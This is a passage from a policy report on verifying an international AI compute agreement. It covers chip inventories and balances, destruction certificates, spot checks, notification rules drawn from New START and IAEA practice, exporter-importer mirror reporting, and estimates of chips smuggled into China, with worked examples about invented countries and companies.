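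Epoch did worse with Amazon's Trainium2 chip. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), it first estimated 2.5 million chips, partly from what it knew of two large Amazon sites, then cut the estimate to 1.4 million when Amazon published its own figure. A verification body that had trusted the first estimate would have wrongly suspected Amazon of hiding over a million chips.

### Chips or H100-equivalents?

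Koopmanschap and Barten take their world total from Epoch's data on ownership. They count 20.2 million "chips", of which 15.7 million belong to identified companies, 1.12 million to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to others. These are almost certainly H100-equivalents, because Epoch estimates that Huawei alone made about 1.25 million AI chips in 2024 and 2025, more than the 1.12 million for all of China. Converted to H100-equivalents, Huawei's chips come to about 710,000. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data adds about 400,000 for Chinese customers' official purchases from Nvidia, which brings the total to 1.11 million, close to the 1.12 million reported.

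The rest of the figures fit too. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Adding its estimates for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the AI developer xAI gives Koopmanschap and Barten's 15.7 million:

| Owner | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle | 14.3 million |
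| CoreWeave | 0.85 million |
| xAI | 0.55 million |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.1 million |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million |

Growth in 2026 has been fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, 2026 would add some 25 million H100-equivalents and bring the total to around 45 million by the end of the year. (This is an extrapolation from Epoch's growth rate, and Epoch itself may arrive at a different total.)

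The number of physical chips differs from the number of H100-equivalents, and the ratio between them keeps changing. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Inspectors should therefore balance each chip model separately and convert to H100-equivalents only at the end. Otherwise, a state could cover up a missing Blackwell with two or three old H100s that it had forgotten to declare.

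### A one percent error

A 1 percent error in the figure of 20.2 million would be 202,000 H100-equivalents, more than five times the computing speed of Marrow Creek. Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that Oracle runs for OpenAI, had about 250,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent of peak speed, as assumed earlier, a hidden site with 202,000 could complete a prohibited training run in three and a half hours. The same error could instead hide about 12,600 clusters of 16 H100-equivalents each. For the larger stock projected for the end of 2026, a 1 percent error would be 450,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 28,000 such clusters.

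Nobody can estimate the world total of AI chips to within 1 percent from public data. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had inflated its total by about 5 percent, or a million H100-equivalents, by failing to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). Its total also leaves out several smaller families of chips, such as Meta's and Microsoft's own. Epoch thinks these make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, but that could still be nearly 2 million H100-equivalents.

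The delay between a chip's sale and its first use is a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, assuming a three-month delay. The other 4 million were in server factories, in transit or waiting for installation. If each owner declared only the chips it had switched on, a fifth of the world's stock would appear to be missing.

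### What a world balance can rule out

Koopmanschap and Barten use the ownership data to put a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. About 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips in their figures have no identified corporate owner. They expect that investigators could trace many of these, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

A limit of a million would be useful because it would rule out a secret project on the scale of Google, which owns about 5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). But the evidence for that limit is weaker than it looks, because Epoch did not trace chips to buildings. For the biggest customers, it mostly estimated each company's share of Nvidia's revenue from analysts' reports, company spending and Nvidia's own remarks, and it put the remainder in "Other". Epoch thinks most of the Nvidia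 chips in that category may belong to smaller cloud companies. Some may have been smuggled into China, where Epoch estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled over two years.

A remainder calculated this way can't show that chips are missing, because it always makes the totals match. A real balance needs a second, independent count, which declarations would provide. With good records from manufacturers and a combined error of a few percent, a world balance could rule out a hidden stock of several million H100-equivalents. It could not rule out a single hidden site with 100,000, and it would be almost useless for detecting clusters of 16. It also could not show which country had the missing chips.

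### One country's books

Country balances are more useful, because a gap in one gives inspectors a government to question. Take an invented country, Lorvia, where all the AI chips are of one model:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, 1 January | 1,000,000 |
| Made in Lorvia | + 50,000 |
| Imported | + 250,000 |
| Exported | − 40,000 |
| Certified destroyed | − 30,000 |
| Expected stock, 31 December | 1,230,000 |
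| Declared stock, 31 December | 1,205,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 25,000 |

Lorvia's officials look into the gap and offer these explanations:

- Operators sent 9,000 faulty chips back to the manufacturer abroad under warranty, and nobody recorded them as exports.
- Server makers had 7,000 imported chips in their warehouses on 31 December, and no owner had declared them yet.
- Operators scrapped 6,000 chips without getting a certificate.
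- A cloud company sold 2,000 used chips to a broker and took them off its books, but the broker did not register them.
- The officials cannot explain the last 1,000.

Lorvia's explanations cover 96 percent of the gap, all but 1,000 chips. Inspectors can check the warranty returns against the manufacturer's records, count the chips in the warehouses and find the broker's customers, but they can't check the 6,000 chips reported as scrapped. Together with the 1,000 unexplained chips, this leaves 7,000 that inspectors can't account for. That many H100s could complete a prohibited training run in about four days.

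A gap of zero would not be conclusive either. If Lorvia had moved 7,000 working chips to a secret site and obtained false certificates for their destruction, its books would still balance.

### Chips that break

Certificates of destruction have to be hard to fake. Each should list the chips by serial number, with the date, the method and the name of a witness who does not work for the owner. It should cover individual chips rather than servers, because a server with eight H100s may break down when only one of them has failed. If the certificate covered the whole server, the owner could report all eight chips as destroyed and keep the seven that still work.

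For warranty returns, the operator needs to log the chip's serial number when it ships the chip, and the manufacturer needs to log it on arrival and report whether it repaired or destroyed the chip. A repaired chip then goes back into the balance of whichever country receives it.

Retired chips have so far made little difference to the world total. Epoch leaves them in its total because sales have grown so fast that old chips are a small part of the stock. But it estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years, so most of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 should be out of service by the end of 2031. Destruction would then be one of the largest entries in the balance, and inspectors who had missed it could not count the chips afterward.

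### Who has the records

Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD know how many chips they have sold, but their first customer is often a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro. The server maker knows which chips went into which server, and a distributor may be the only one that knows who bought the server. Investigators would have to match these records by serial number, and they would lose track of some chips at each step.

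They also couldn't trust every company's records. Epoch's methodology mentions a 2026 US indictment that accuses several Supermicro employees of sending at least $500 million worth of Nvidia servers to China. It also cites an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered. Comparing orders with installed chips is a chip balance for a single company, so an official chip balance could have raised the same question.

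Google and Amazon have simpler records because they design chips mainly for their own data centers. These chips provide almost a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch. But the same company reports the purchases and declares the stock, so the verification body would also need figures from suppliers such as Broadcom.

The records need to go back at least to 2022, when Epoch's data on Nvidia begin. If the world's stock reaches 45 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, nearly four-fifths of it will have been sold in the previous two years. Records for those two years would be enough to look for a very large hidden site, but not to check compliance with a threshold of 16 chips, because the older stock would still total almost 10 million H100-equivalents, less any that had been scrapped.

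### Spot checks

Companies will not want to hand over complete customer lists. They could instead deposit a sealed copy of their sales records, which they could not alter later, and open only the entries that inspectors picked at random. The state where each sampled chip ended up would then have to show inspectors the chip or its certificate of destruction. Because the sample comes from sales records, it can include chips that an owner never registered.

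Sampling works well against large-scale cheating. A sample of about 300 would probably expose a 1 percent gap in a world stock of 20.2 million chips, just as it would at Marrow Creek. But to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single hidden cluster of 16, inspectors would need to check about 17 percent of all chips, or nearly 3.5 million.

Chips lost or scrapped without any intent to hide them make spot checks harder to interpret. If owners had scrapped 1 percent of all chips without certificates, a sample of 300 would include three missing chips on average, even if nobody was hiding any. Inspectors would have to investigate each one, and they might never be able to tell whether it had been scrapped or hidden. The reliability of spot checks therefore depends on the quality of the destruction records.

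### Chips made in China

The figures for Chinese chips are much less certain. Epoch found estimates of Huawei's 2025 production ranging from 200,000 AI chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The lower figure may count only chips made entirely within China. Epoch settled on about 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis gave far more detail. The speed of these chips is also uncertain, with published figures for one model differing by more than 40 percent.

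Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, does publish unit figures. Its annual report lists 127,673 chips made in 2025 and 117,436 sold. The growth rates in the same report imply that it made about 25,000 in 2024 but sold about 39,000. The extra 14,000 may have come from older stock, or the two figures may not cover the same products. Epoch assumes the extra chips were small, cheap ones for use outside data centers. A verification body would have to ask Cambricon to explain the difference.

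Estimates of China's total holdings vary too. Epoch's ownership data give Chinese companies just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while its newer estimate from customs records is that about 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China. The first figure counts chips by owner and the second by location, so they can differ when Chinese companies own chips abroad or foreign companies own chips in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* leaves the question unanswered but tries two methods, counting chips from every source and working back from how much computing Chinese AI models need.

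The seller of an imported chip is usually in another country and can contradict a false declaration. When Huawei designs a chip, has it made in China and sells it to a Chinese company, all the records are in China, so other governments would also want data from the factories. China could raise a similar concern about the United States, because American companies design and own most of the world's AI chips.

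## Keeping declarations current: updates and notice of new construction

A declaration of AI chips starts to go out of date when the next delivery arrives. A state can keep it current with periodic updates that restate the whole inventory and with notices of single events, such as a shipment of chips, sent shortly before or after they happen. It can also give early notice of data centers that companies plan to build.

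The draft by Scher and colleagues combines updates at least every 90 days with notices of specific events. Any transfer of AI chips would need 14 days' notice and approval, and inspectors could watch it. In an emergency, a party could move the chips first and report the move as soon as practicable. Any destruction of chips would have to be supervised and follow approved methods, and owners would need permission to resell parts. But the draft's articles on existing chips and on chip production do not require early notice of new data centers.

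### Five thousand chips a week

Suppose Orrin Cloud, the invented operator of Marrow Creek, installs 5,000 H100s a week across its sites. In 90 days it would install about 64,000, and the register could be missing all of them just before an update. Updates alone are too slow, because the chips from one week could complete a prohibited training run in about six days (at 16-bit precision and 40 percent of peak speed, as before).

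The draft's transfer notices would arrive soon enough, but the rule covers too many transfers. Read literally, it would make a university wait two weeks before sending a single faulty chip back to the manufacturer. At the failure rate assumed earlier, Marrow Creek would replace about 29 chips a week, and each replacement involves a transfer in both directions. Under the draft, the technical body would presume approval for transfers within and between member states, but the wait would be just as long. Orrin can plan its regular deliveries 14 days ahead without much trouble, so the wait would mainly affect repairs and urgent moves.

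The number of notices also depends on what each one covers. The world might add about 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would be about 10 million chips if they were all Blackwells. At 72 chips to a rack, a notice for every rack would mean about 380 notices a day worldwide, even if each rack moved only once. A notice for every shipment of 1,000 chips would mean about 27 a day.

### How New START did it

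The United States and Russia exchanged notices like these for 12 years under New START, a 2010 treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Each side sent a full set of data within 45 days of the treaty taking effect in February 2011, and a new set every six months. Between updates, each side had to report most changes within five days, although changes in warhead numbers could wait for the next update. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier. The blank notice form published by the U.S. Department of Defense has fields for the type of item, its location and identifier, the new total, the date of the change, and remarks.

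Some events required advance notice. A side had to give 48 hours' warning before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, so that the other side's satellites could watch it leave. It had to give 30 days' warning before it began to destroy or convert a weapon, and then report when the work started and finished. If the method of destruction left the casing of a solid-fuelled missile's first stage intact, the side had to cut it, crush it or punch a large hole in it. It then generally left the remains in the open for 60 days so that satellites could see them. Other notices covered missile launches, longer trips by bombers and the arrival of inspectors.

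By February 2023, the United States and Russia had exchanged 25,449 notices under New START, or about six a day. Large chip shipments would require 27 notices a day, which would be more work but still manageable for an international office. New START was also easier because each government owned all the weapons it had to report, whereas a government reporting chips would first have to get the information from companies like Orrin.

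### Which movements need a notice

A compute agreement could borrow New START's periods and keep the draft's 14 days for the riskiest moves:

| Event | Suggested duty |
|---|---|
| Delivery of more than 16 H100-equivalents to a declared site | Notice 48 hours before, confirmation within five days of arrival |
| Move of more than 16 H100-equivalents to an undeclared site | 14 days' notice and approval |
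| Exchange of a faulty chip for a new one | Both serial numbers in the next update |
| Move between racks in one building, with the same links | Next update |
| New links that join separate clusters | Notice before the work starts |
| Destruction | 30 days' notice, a witness and a certificate |

A company could avoid the first two duties by splitting its deliveries into lots of 16, so the limit should apply to everything a site receives in a month. The exemption for faulty chips also needs a cap. If Marrow Creek suddenly reported 300 failures a week instead of 29, inspectors should ask to see the broken chips.

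### What an inspector expects to find

Notices let an inspector work out what should be at a site on a given day. Suppose notices had dated the changes in Marrow Creek's quarterly books: 1,200 H100s arrived on 9 July, 300 left for another declared site on 20 July, and the operator destroyed 150 on 2 August. Inspectors who arrive on 10 August should find the 24,750 chips recorded in the books.

If the inspectors find 23,950 chips, the operator has to explain why 800 are missing. Without the notices, the operator could say it had shipped them out the week before, and the inspectors would have to wait until the next update to learn whether it had reported the move. Serial numbers let the inspectors check the notices too. The 300 chips that left on 20 July should be at the other site, and if they went abroad, they should appear in the importer's records.

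The five days allowed for reporting leave a small gap, because an operator could claim that it was about to send a notice. New START's inspections of missile bases handled this problem well. The hosts first declared how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors then chose one missile to check. Similarly, Marrow Creek's operator could give inspectors a current list of racks when they arrived and let them choose which to open.

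### When the notices stop

New START's data exchange outlasted its inspections by about three years. The United States and Russia halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to restart them, but the two countries kept exchanging data and notices. On 21 February 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. He said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. A week later, Russia stopped sending any of the data and notices the treaty required. The United States withheld its own data from March and its notices from June.

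An article from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, describes the reports on bombers as the final straw before Russia suspended New START. Russia had to tell the United States where its heavy bombers were while Ukraine was striking Russian airbases, apparently with help from American intelligence. Putin's stated conditions for returning to the treaty were much broader, so this is at most part of the explanation. But a state at war might object to reporting where its chips are for the same reason.

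In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department expressed high confidence, even without the data, that Russia engaged in no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But it thought Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. The department conceded that data and inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty.

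Something similar would probably happen with chips. If a state stopped reporting, intelligence services could still notice a new campus the size of Stargate Abilene. They could not notice another 1,000 chips in an existing building, though an addition of that size matters for an agreement with a low threshold.

Although other notices stopped, the United States kept sending notices of missile launches and major exercises because separate agreements from 1988 and 1989 required them, according to the U.S. State Department (2023). Negotiators of a compute agreement could likewise put the most important notices, such as those for very large shipments, in a separate agreement that might stay in force during a dispute over the main one.

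New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but President Trump declined and called for a new treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). On 11 February, Russian officials said that Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) reports. That promise does not oblige either country to send data, so each must judge the other's compliance mainly from its own intelligence.

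A long gap also makes the old inventory less useful. At 5,000 chips a week, Orrin alone could install 260,000 unreported chips in a year. In Iran, inspectors have not returned to the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. More than a year later, the IAEA said it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the enriched uranium declared there (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). A state that resumes reporting after a long gap should therefore have to make a new first declaration and let inspectors check it from the beginning.

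### The decision to build

New START let a side report a new missile silo after building it, but the IAEA wants to know about nuclear facilities much earlier. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state must give the agency design information about each new facility. Code 3.1 of a technical supplement to the agreement sets the deadline. In the original version, the deadline was normally 180 days before the facility first received nuclear material, so a state could legally spend years building a reactor without telling the IAEA.

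In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA's board changed its rule on when states must report new facilities. A state now has to inform the agency as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorises its construction, and then send more detail as the design develops.

Iran accepted the new version in 2003, but in 2007 it told the IAEA that it was going back to the old one. The IAEA replied that a state could not do that on its own. In September 2009 Iran revealed that it was building an enrichment plant at Fordow, near the city of Qom. No nuclear material had arrived yet, so under the old rule Iran could say it was reporting early. Under the new rule it was about two years late, even going by the date Iran gave for its decision to build.

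The two sides had a similar dispute over a planned power reactor at Darkhovin. The IAEA asked for preliminary design information in 2007, and Iran supplied some in September 2009, less than two and a half years before it planned to start construction. The agency said this was late and asked for more detail. Iran refused until its nuclear deal with the major powers took effect around the end of 2015, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Darkhovin Nuclear Power Reactor Another Blemish on Iran’s Safeguards Compliance*.

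The IAEA has the better legal argument, because one party cannot normally rewrite an agreement alone, but that argument did not get the agency the information any sooner. The dispute is a good reason to put the rule on new construction in the main text of an AI agreement, where it would be harder for a government to claim that it could go back to an older version.

Syria ignored the rule. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that it said was a secret reactor. Syria denied any undeclared nuclear activity, obstructed the IAEA's investigation and cleared the site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. In 2011 the IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its obligations. The case was still open when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in 2024. In September 2026 the IAEA confirmed that the building was a reactor under construction,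 as Murphy reports. It also confirmed that Syria had about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a connected site, 55 tonnes of it already in fuel rods. The new government supplied the missing design information 19 years after the bombing. The board voted to close the case (Reuters' *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, 2026).

Under the 1992 rule, a state cannot excuse a half-built secret reactor by saying that its declaration is not due yet, though the rule could not reveal a reactor that Syria meant to hide. If an AI agreement did not require early notice and satellites photographed an undeclared data center with its own power plant, the state could say that it would declare the site once the chips arrived.

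### A data center in 122 days

Companies can build data centers much faster than states build reactors. Colossus, a cluster xAI installed in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, is an extreme case. The local chamber of commerce announced the project on 5 June 2024. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said on 22 July that training had begun. In early September he said that 100,000 H100s were online, 122 days after work started. By that count, work began in early May, about a month before the announcement. On 7 November the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's public power company, approved xAI's request for 150 megawatts. By then the cluster had been running for months, partly on gas turbines xAI had brought to the site.

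Grid connection approval would therefore have been a useless trigger for notice in Memphis. A land purchase would also have worked poorly, because the factory already existed and companies often buy land they never build on. The start of work would have given at most 122 days' warning. The IAEA's old deadline, 180 days before the first material arrives, was too lax for reactors, but it would have been quite strict for a builder as fast as xAI, requiring notice at least two months before work began.

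Most large projects take longer. Here is an invented timetable for a 100-megawatt site that Tessel Property builds and Orrin Cloud rents, with a suggested notice for each step:

| Month | Step | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tessel buys land | None |
| 4 | Tessel applies for a grid connection | Region, power capacity and expected opening date |
| 12 | Builders start work | Exact location and site plan |
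| 18 | Orrin signs the lease and orders 60,000 chips | Operator, type and number of chips |
| 24 | First power and first chips | Notice of each delivery |
| 30 | Full load | Complete entry in the next update |

To cover cases like Memphis, the first notice should be due when the developer applies for grid power, orders large generators, signs a building contract or orders the chips, whichever comes first. Officials can check each of these against another company's records, which they can't do with an internal decision to build.

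The drawback of this rule is that the list would fill with sites that nobody builds, because a developer may apply to several utilities for one project and keep only the best offer. Tessel would have to report cancelled plans too, and inspectors would need to check some of them, since a cancelled project would be a good cover for a secret one.

### Expansions, leases and changes of use

Expansions can be as fast as new construction. xAI says it doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips in another 92 days, so nearly all of that growth could have fallen between two of the draft's updates. The threshold for requiring notice of an expansion is safer as a fixed number of chips or megawatts than as a percentage. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 10 percent threshold would exempt the addition of 9,999 more, and those added chips could complete a prohibited run in about three days.

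In a leased building, the first notice has to come from the landlord. Tessel, the landlord, may start building before it has a tenant, and may not know whether the tenant will install AI chips or ordinary servers. The agreement could require Tessel to report any new building above a certain power capacity, and require Orrin, the tenant, to report the chips when it signs the lease. Tessel's reports would cover many buildings that never hold an AI chip, but without them the first notice might come only weeks before the chips arrive.

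A change of use is harder to see, because a company can convert a site without building anything. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, already has the power supply and much of the cooling that AI chips need. A data center can also become more dangerous without receiving any new chips. If Orrin rewired a hall of separate servers so that they could work together on one large training run, the chip count and serial numbers would stay the same.

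In early 2023 the IAEA reported that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges at Fordow in a way "substantially different" from what it had declared, according to a Reuters report carried by Arab News. The agency objected that Iran had not told it in advance. Since registers under the AI draft would list the links between chips, a duty to give notice before changing those links would be easy to add.

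### Plans that companies want to keep secret

Companies have good reasons to keep their construction plans secret. A landowner who learns that a company needs his field for a 100-megawatt campus can raise the price. A rival that learns when the company's data center will open can guess when the company's next model will be ready.

Giving notice in stages reduces this problem. At month 4 in the invented timetable, Tessel reveals only a region, a power figure and a date. It gives the exact location when construction starts, by which time the site is visible to neighbours and in satellite images anyway.

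Tessel could also deposit its full plans with the verification body in a dated, sealed file. The body would open the file when construction began, or earlier if it found unexplained work in the region. The file would prove that Tessel had reported on time, but it would not help anyone look for hidden sites until it was opened. Both sides would also have to trust whoever held it. If the United States and China were checking each other without an international body, each would have to leave its companies' sealed plans with its main rival or find a third country to keep them.

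## Matching what exporters and importers report

When AI chips cross a border, the exporting and importing governments can each report the shipment, which is called mirror reporting. A chip balance can show that a country is missing several thousand chips, while a mismatch between the two trade reports can lead a checker to the shipment in which the chips disappeared. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2022), quoted on GunPolicy.org, describes the double reporting of arms sales as "a built-in verification mechanism", though it adds that not all the reports match.

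### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The United Nations set up its arms register in December 1991, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, to warn of dangerous build-ups of weapons. Each year the UN asks every member state to voluntarily report its exports and imports of tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and their launchers.

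124 states reported for 2001, but only 41 had reported for 2021 by September 2022, according to *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022). Much of the decline came from states with nothing to declare. In the early 2000s, 59 percent of submissions were "nil returns", which state that a country had no imports or exports, but by 2020 the share was 10 percent. Without a nil return, a checker can't tell whether a country denies a shipment or just hasn't filed a report.

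The main gap is in reporting by importers. *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (Wezeman, 2019) found that nine of the ten largest exporters had reported for that year but only three of the ten largest importers. Half of the 306 entries in the exporters' reports named buyers that had not reported. The UN estimates that the register captures over 90 percent of the world's arms trade, but for much of that trade only the seller has reported.

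Even when both governments report, they seldom agree. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2015) looked at 50 cases in which both the exporter and the importer had filed a report. The two sides gave the same figures in five cases and different figures in six. In the other 39, one side's report left out the transfer.

Wezeman found somewhat better agreement with a looser test, which counted entries as matching if their numbers differed by no more than 25 percent. By this test, 20 of the 81 export entries that should have had a counterpart matched, as did 20 of 53 import entries. A 25 percent margin would be far too wide for chips, since it would allow a difference of 12,500 on a shipment of 50,000.

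Many mismatches have innocent explanations, and reports on chips would produce similar ones:

| Cause | Example from arms reports | Equivalent for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The United States left out F-16s it handed over to Iraq in 2014, perhaps because they flew there only in 2015 | A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January |
| Definitions | The United States does not count leased weapons as transfers, but importers often do | The exporter counts chips and the importer counts servers |
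| Source of the figure | Britain reported 8 Typhoon aircraft for Saudi Arabia, an average based on its licences, while the manufacturer reported 11 | The exporter reports the number on the licence |
| Temporary moves | Slovakia listed armoured vehicles that had apparently come only for an overhaul | Faulty chips go abroad for repair and come back |
| Transit | Some Central European countries list weapons that are only passing through | Chips stop in a free-trade zone on the way |

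Secrecy also causes mismatches. Australia reported importing American missiles or launchers in 2017 but entered the number as "Not declared", while the United States reported four. One strength of mirror reporting is that a state cannot hide a figure unless its trading partner hides it too.

### Compulsory reports

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 made similar reports compulsory for its members, and this helped. By March 2019, 61 percent of the states that owed a treaty report for 2017 had filed one, against 25 percent for the UN register, according to Wezeman. Eighteen countries reported under the treaty but not to the register, although the register covers nearly the same data, which they had already compiled. A party can now let the treaty's secretariat forward its report to the UN, and 39 of the 72 parties that reported in 2024 did so, according to the secretariat (Arms Trade Treaty, 2025).

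Reporting is compulsory, but not every party does it. In 2025, 113 of the treaty's 116 parties had to report (Stimson Center, 2025). Only 68 percent of parties had submitted a report for 2024 by the cut-off date for an analysis by the campaign group Control Arms (2026). Parties may also report the transfers they authorised instead of those that took place, or give the value of transfers instead of the number of items. Either choice can make it impossible to match an exporter's report with an importer's.

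More parties are also keeping their reports from the public. Holtom and colleagues counted two of 54 parties doing so in the first year and 20 of 64 for 2021. Only other parties can match those reports. An AI verification body would receive both sides' reports, so it could compare them even if it promised states confidentiality.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol requires less of importers. Every quarter, a state reports its exports of listed equipment and materials, such as centrifuges and very pure graphite, with the quantity, date and intended place of use. The importing state has to confirm these details only if the IAEA asks. This saves a lot of work, but the importer learns the exporter's figure before it answers, so a careless or dishonest government can repeat it. For chips, both governments should report before either sees the other's figure.

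Even countries with few chips should report their trade in them, because smugglers may well choose a country that nobody expects to report. The IAEA likewise requires states with very little nuclear material to report imports and exports of it.

### From a packaging plant to a data center

Suppose Orrin Cloud, the invented operator of Marrow Creek, orders 8,000 H100s for a site in Lorvia, the invented country whose chip balance showed a shortfall. A plant in Taiwan joins the processors and their memory into finished chips and sends them to a server maker in Malaysia. The server maker puts eight chips in each server, along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards, and ships the 1,000 servers to a distributor in Singapore, which sends them to Lorvia.

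Each border crossing produces customs records, but they describe the chips poorly. Most countries classify goods using the same six-digit customs codes, and the code for processors covers chips for phones and cars as well as for AI, so the record of the first crossing doesn't show the type of chip. At the second crossing, customs records 1,000 computers but not the number of chips inside them, and the declared value covers the whole server. A high price per server suggests that it contains AI chips, but a smuggler can understate the price.

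Records of the last crossing may disagree about where the servers came from. Importers usually record the country where goods were made, while exporters record the destination they know of. Lorvia may therefore list the servers as Malaysian, although Singapore reports exporting them. The reported values will also differ slightly, because most countries include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not of exports.

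Customs data can help find a suspicious route, but they are too crude for matching. An agreement would need separate reports, drawn from the server makers' records, that list each chip's model and serial number. Governments should report physical movements rather than sales, because Nvidia may sell the chips from California even though they never enter the United States on this route.

Taiwan would have to report the first leg, and China would object to an agreement that treated Taiwan as a state. The IAEA has managed a similar problem. Its 2002 booklet lists "70 States and Taiwan, China" as having facilities under routine inspection. An AI agreement could use similar wording.

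### A gap of 4,000 chips

Now suppose that another invented country, Estmark, reports exporting 50,000 AI chips to Lorvia in one year, while Lorvia reports importing 46,000 from Estmark. By Wezeman's test the two reports match. A verification body would still want to explain the difference:

| Step | Chips |
|---|---|
| Estmark's reported exports to Lorvia | 50,000 |
| Left Estmark in December, arrived the following January | − 2,300 |
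| Left the previous December, arrived this January | + 500 |
| Went through a Lorvian free-trade zone to a third country, Varenna | − 1,400 |
| Imports that Lorvia should have reported | 46,800 |
| Imports that Lorvia did report | 46,000 |
| Unexplained | 800 |

The timing correction applies at both the start and the end of the year, because each year's reports also include chips that left at the end of the previous year. Inspectors can check the correction against the shipping papers and Lorvia's next report, which should include the 2,300 chips. They can check the re-export by asking Varenna. If Varenna has no record of the 1,400 chips, the unexplained total rises to 2,200.

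That leaves 800 chips, enough to complete a prohibited training run in about five weeks (at 16-bit precision and 40 percent of peak speed, as before). Inspectors could identify the missing chips by serial number. If they came from forty different shipments, clerical errors are the most likely explanation, but if all 800 went to one distributor in the same week, inspectors should visit that distributor.

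Governments would find these errors sooner by matching each delivery as it arrived, using advance notices and confirmations, than by waiting for annual totals. The United States and its partners could try this among themselves before any wider agreement exists. Their November accord on AI supply chains sets up working groups on weak points in the chains, according to Business Today.

### Chips smuggled to China

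Smuggled chips leave no accurate import record, so analysts have to estimate their number indirectly. They can compare what a suspect company ordered with what it installed, look for odd patterns in customs records, or work back from the computing power that Chinese AI models must have needed. The resulting ranges are therefore wide, with Scher and colleagues estimating 100,000 to 1 million H100s and Epoch AI estimating 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

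Inferring a country's chip imports from the models its developers build can mislead. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China. Even if he is right, this would not show that anyone smuggled the chips, because the companies could have rented them in another country.

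Court cases account for a small part of the estimated total. At $31,000 per H100, the $500 million in the Supermicro indictment would buy about 16,000 chips, or roughly a sixth of the lowest estimate.

In 2024 the US Commerce Department began a larger investigation into Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with the alleged shortfall of chips. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

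The department did not add Megaspeed and six linked firms to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, until 23 November 2026, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026). The department based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion. A criminal investigation is under way, and Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

Politics may explain some of the delay. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios report based on six unnamed sources, that President Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled it. At the November meeting, Lutnick reportedly warned of a trade war with China. The Commerce Department denied part of this account. By then it had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than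 a decade, according to The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*.

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the department's November rule on remote access singles out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion.

Mirror reporting alone might not have exposed a scheme like the one alleged. If a company imports chips into Singapore openly, the exporter's report and Singapore's will match. Any diversion happens afterwards, when the chips leave without an export report. Detecting that would require a chip balance.

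Declared exports can be passed on to another country, as has happened with weapons. Ukraine reported to the UN arms register that it had delivered tanks and artillery to Kenya in 2007, and investigators later concluded that at least some of the arms sent to Kenya had gone on to South Sudan. The register entry was still useful because governments could raise it with one another and the public could ask what Kenya was doing.

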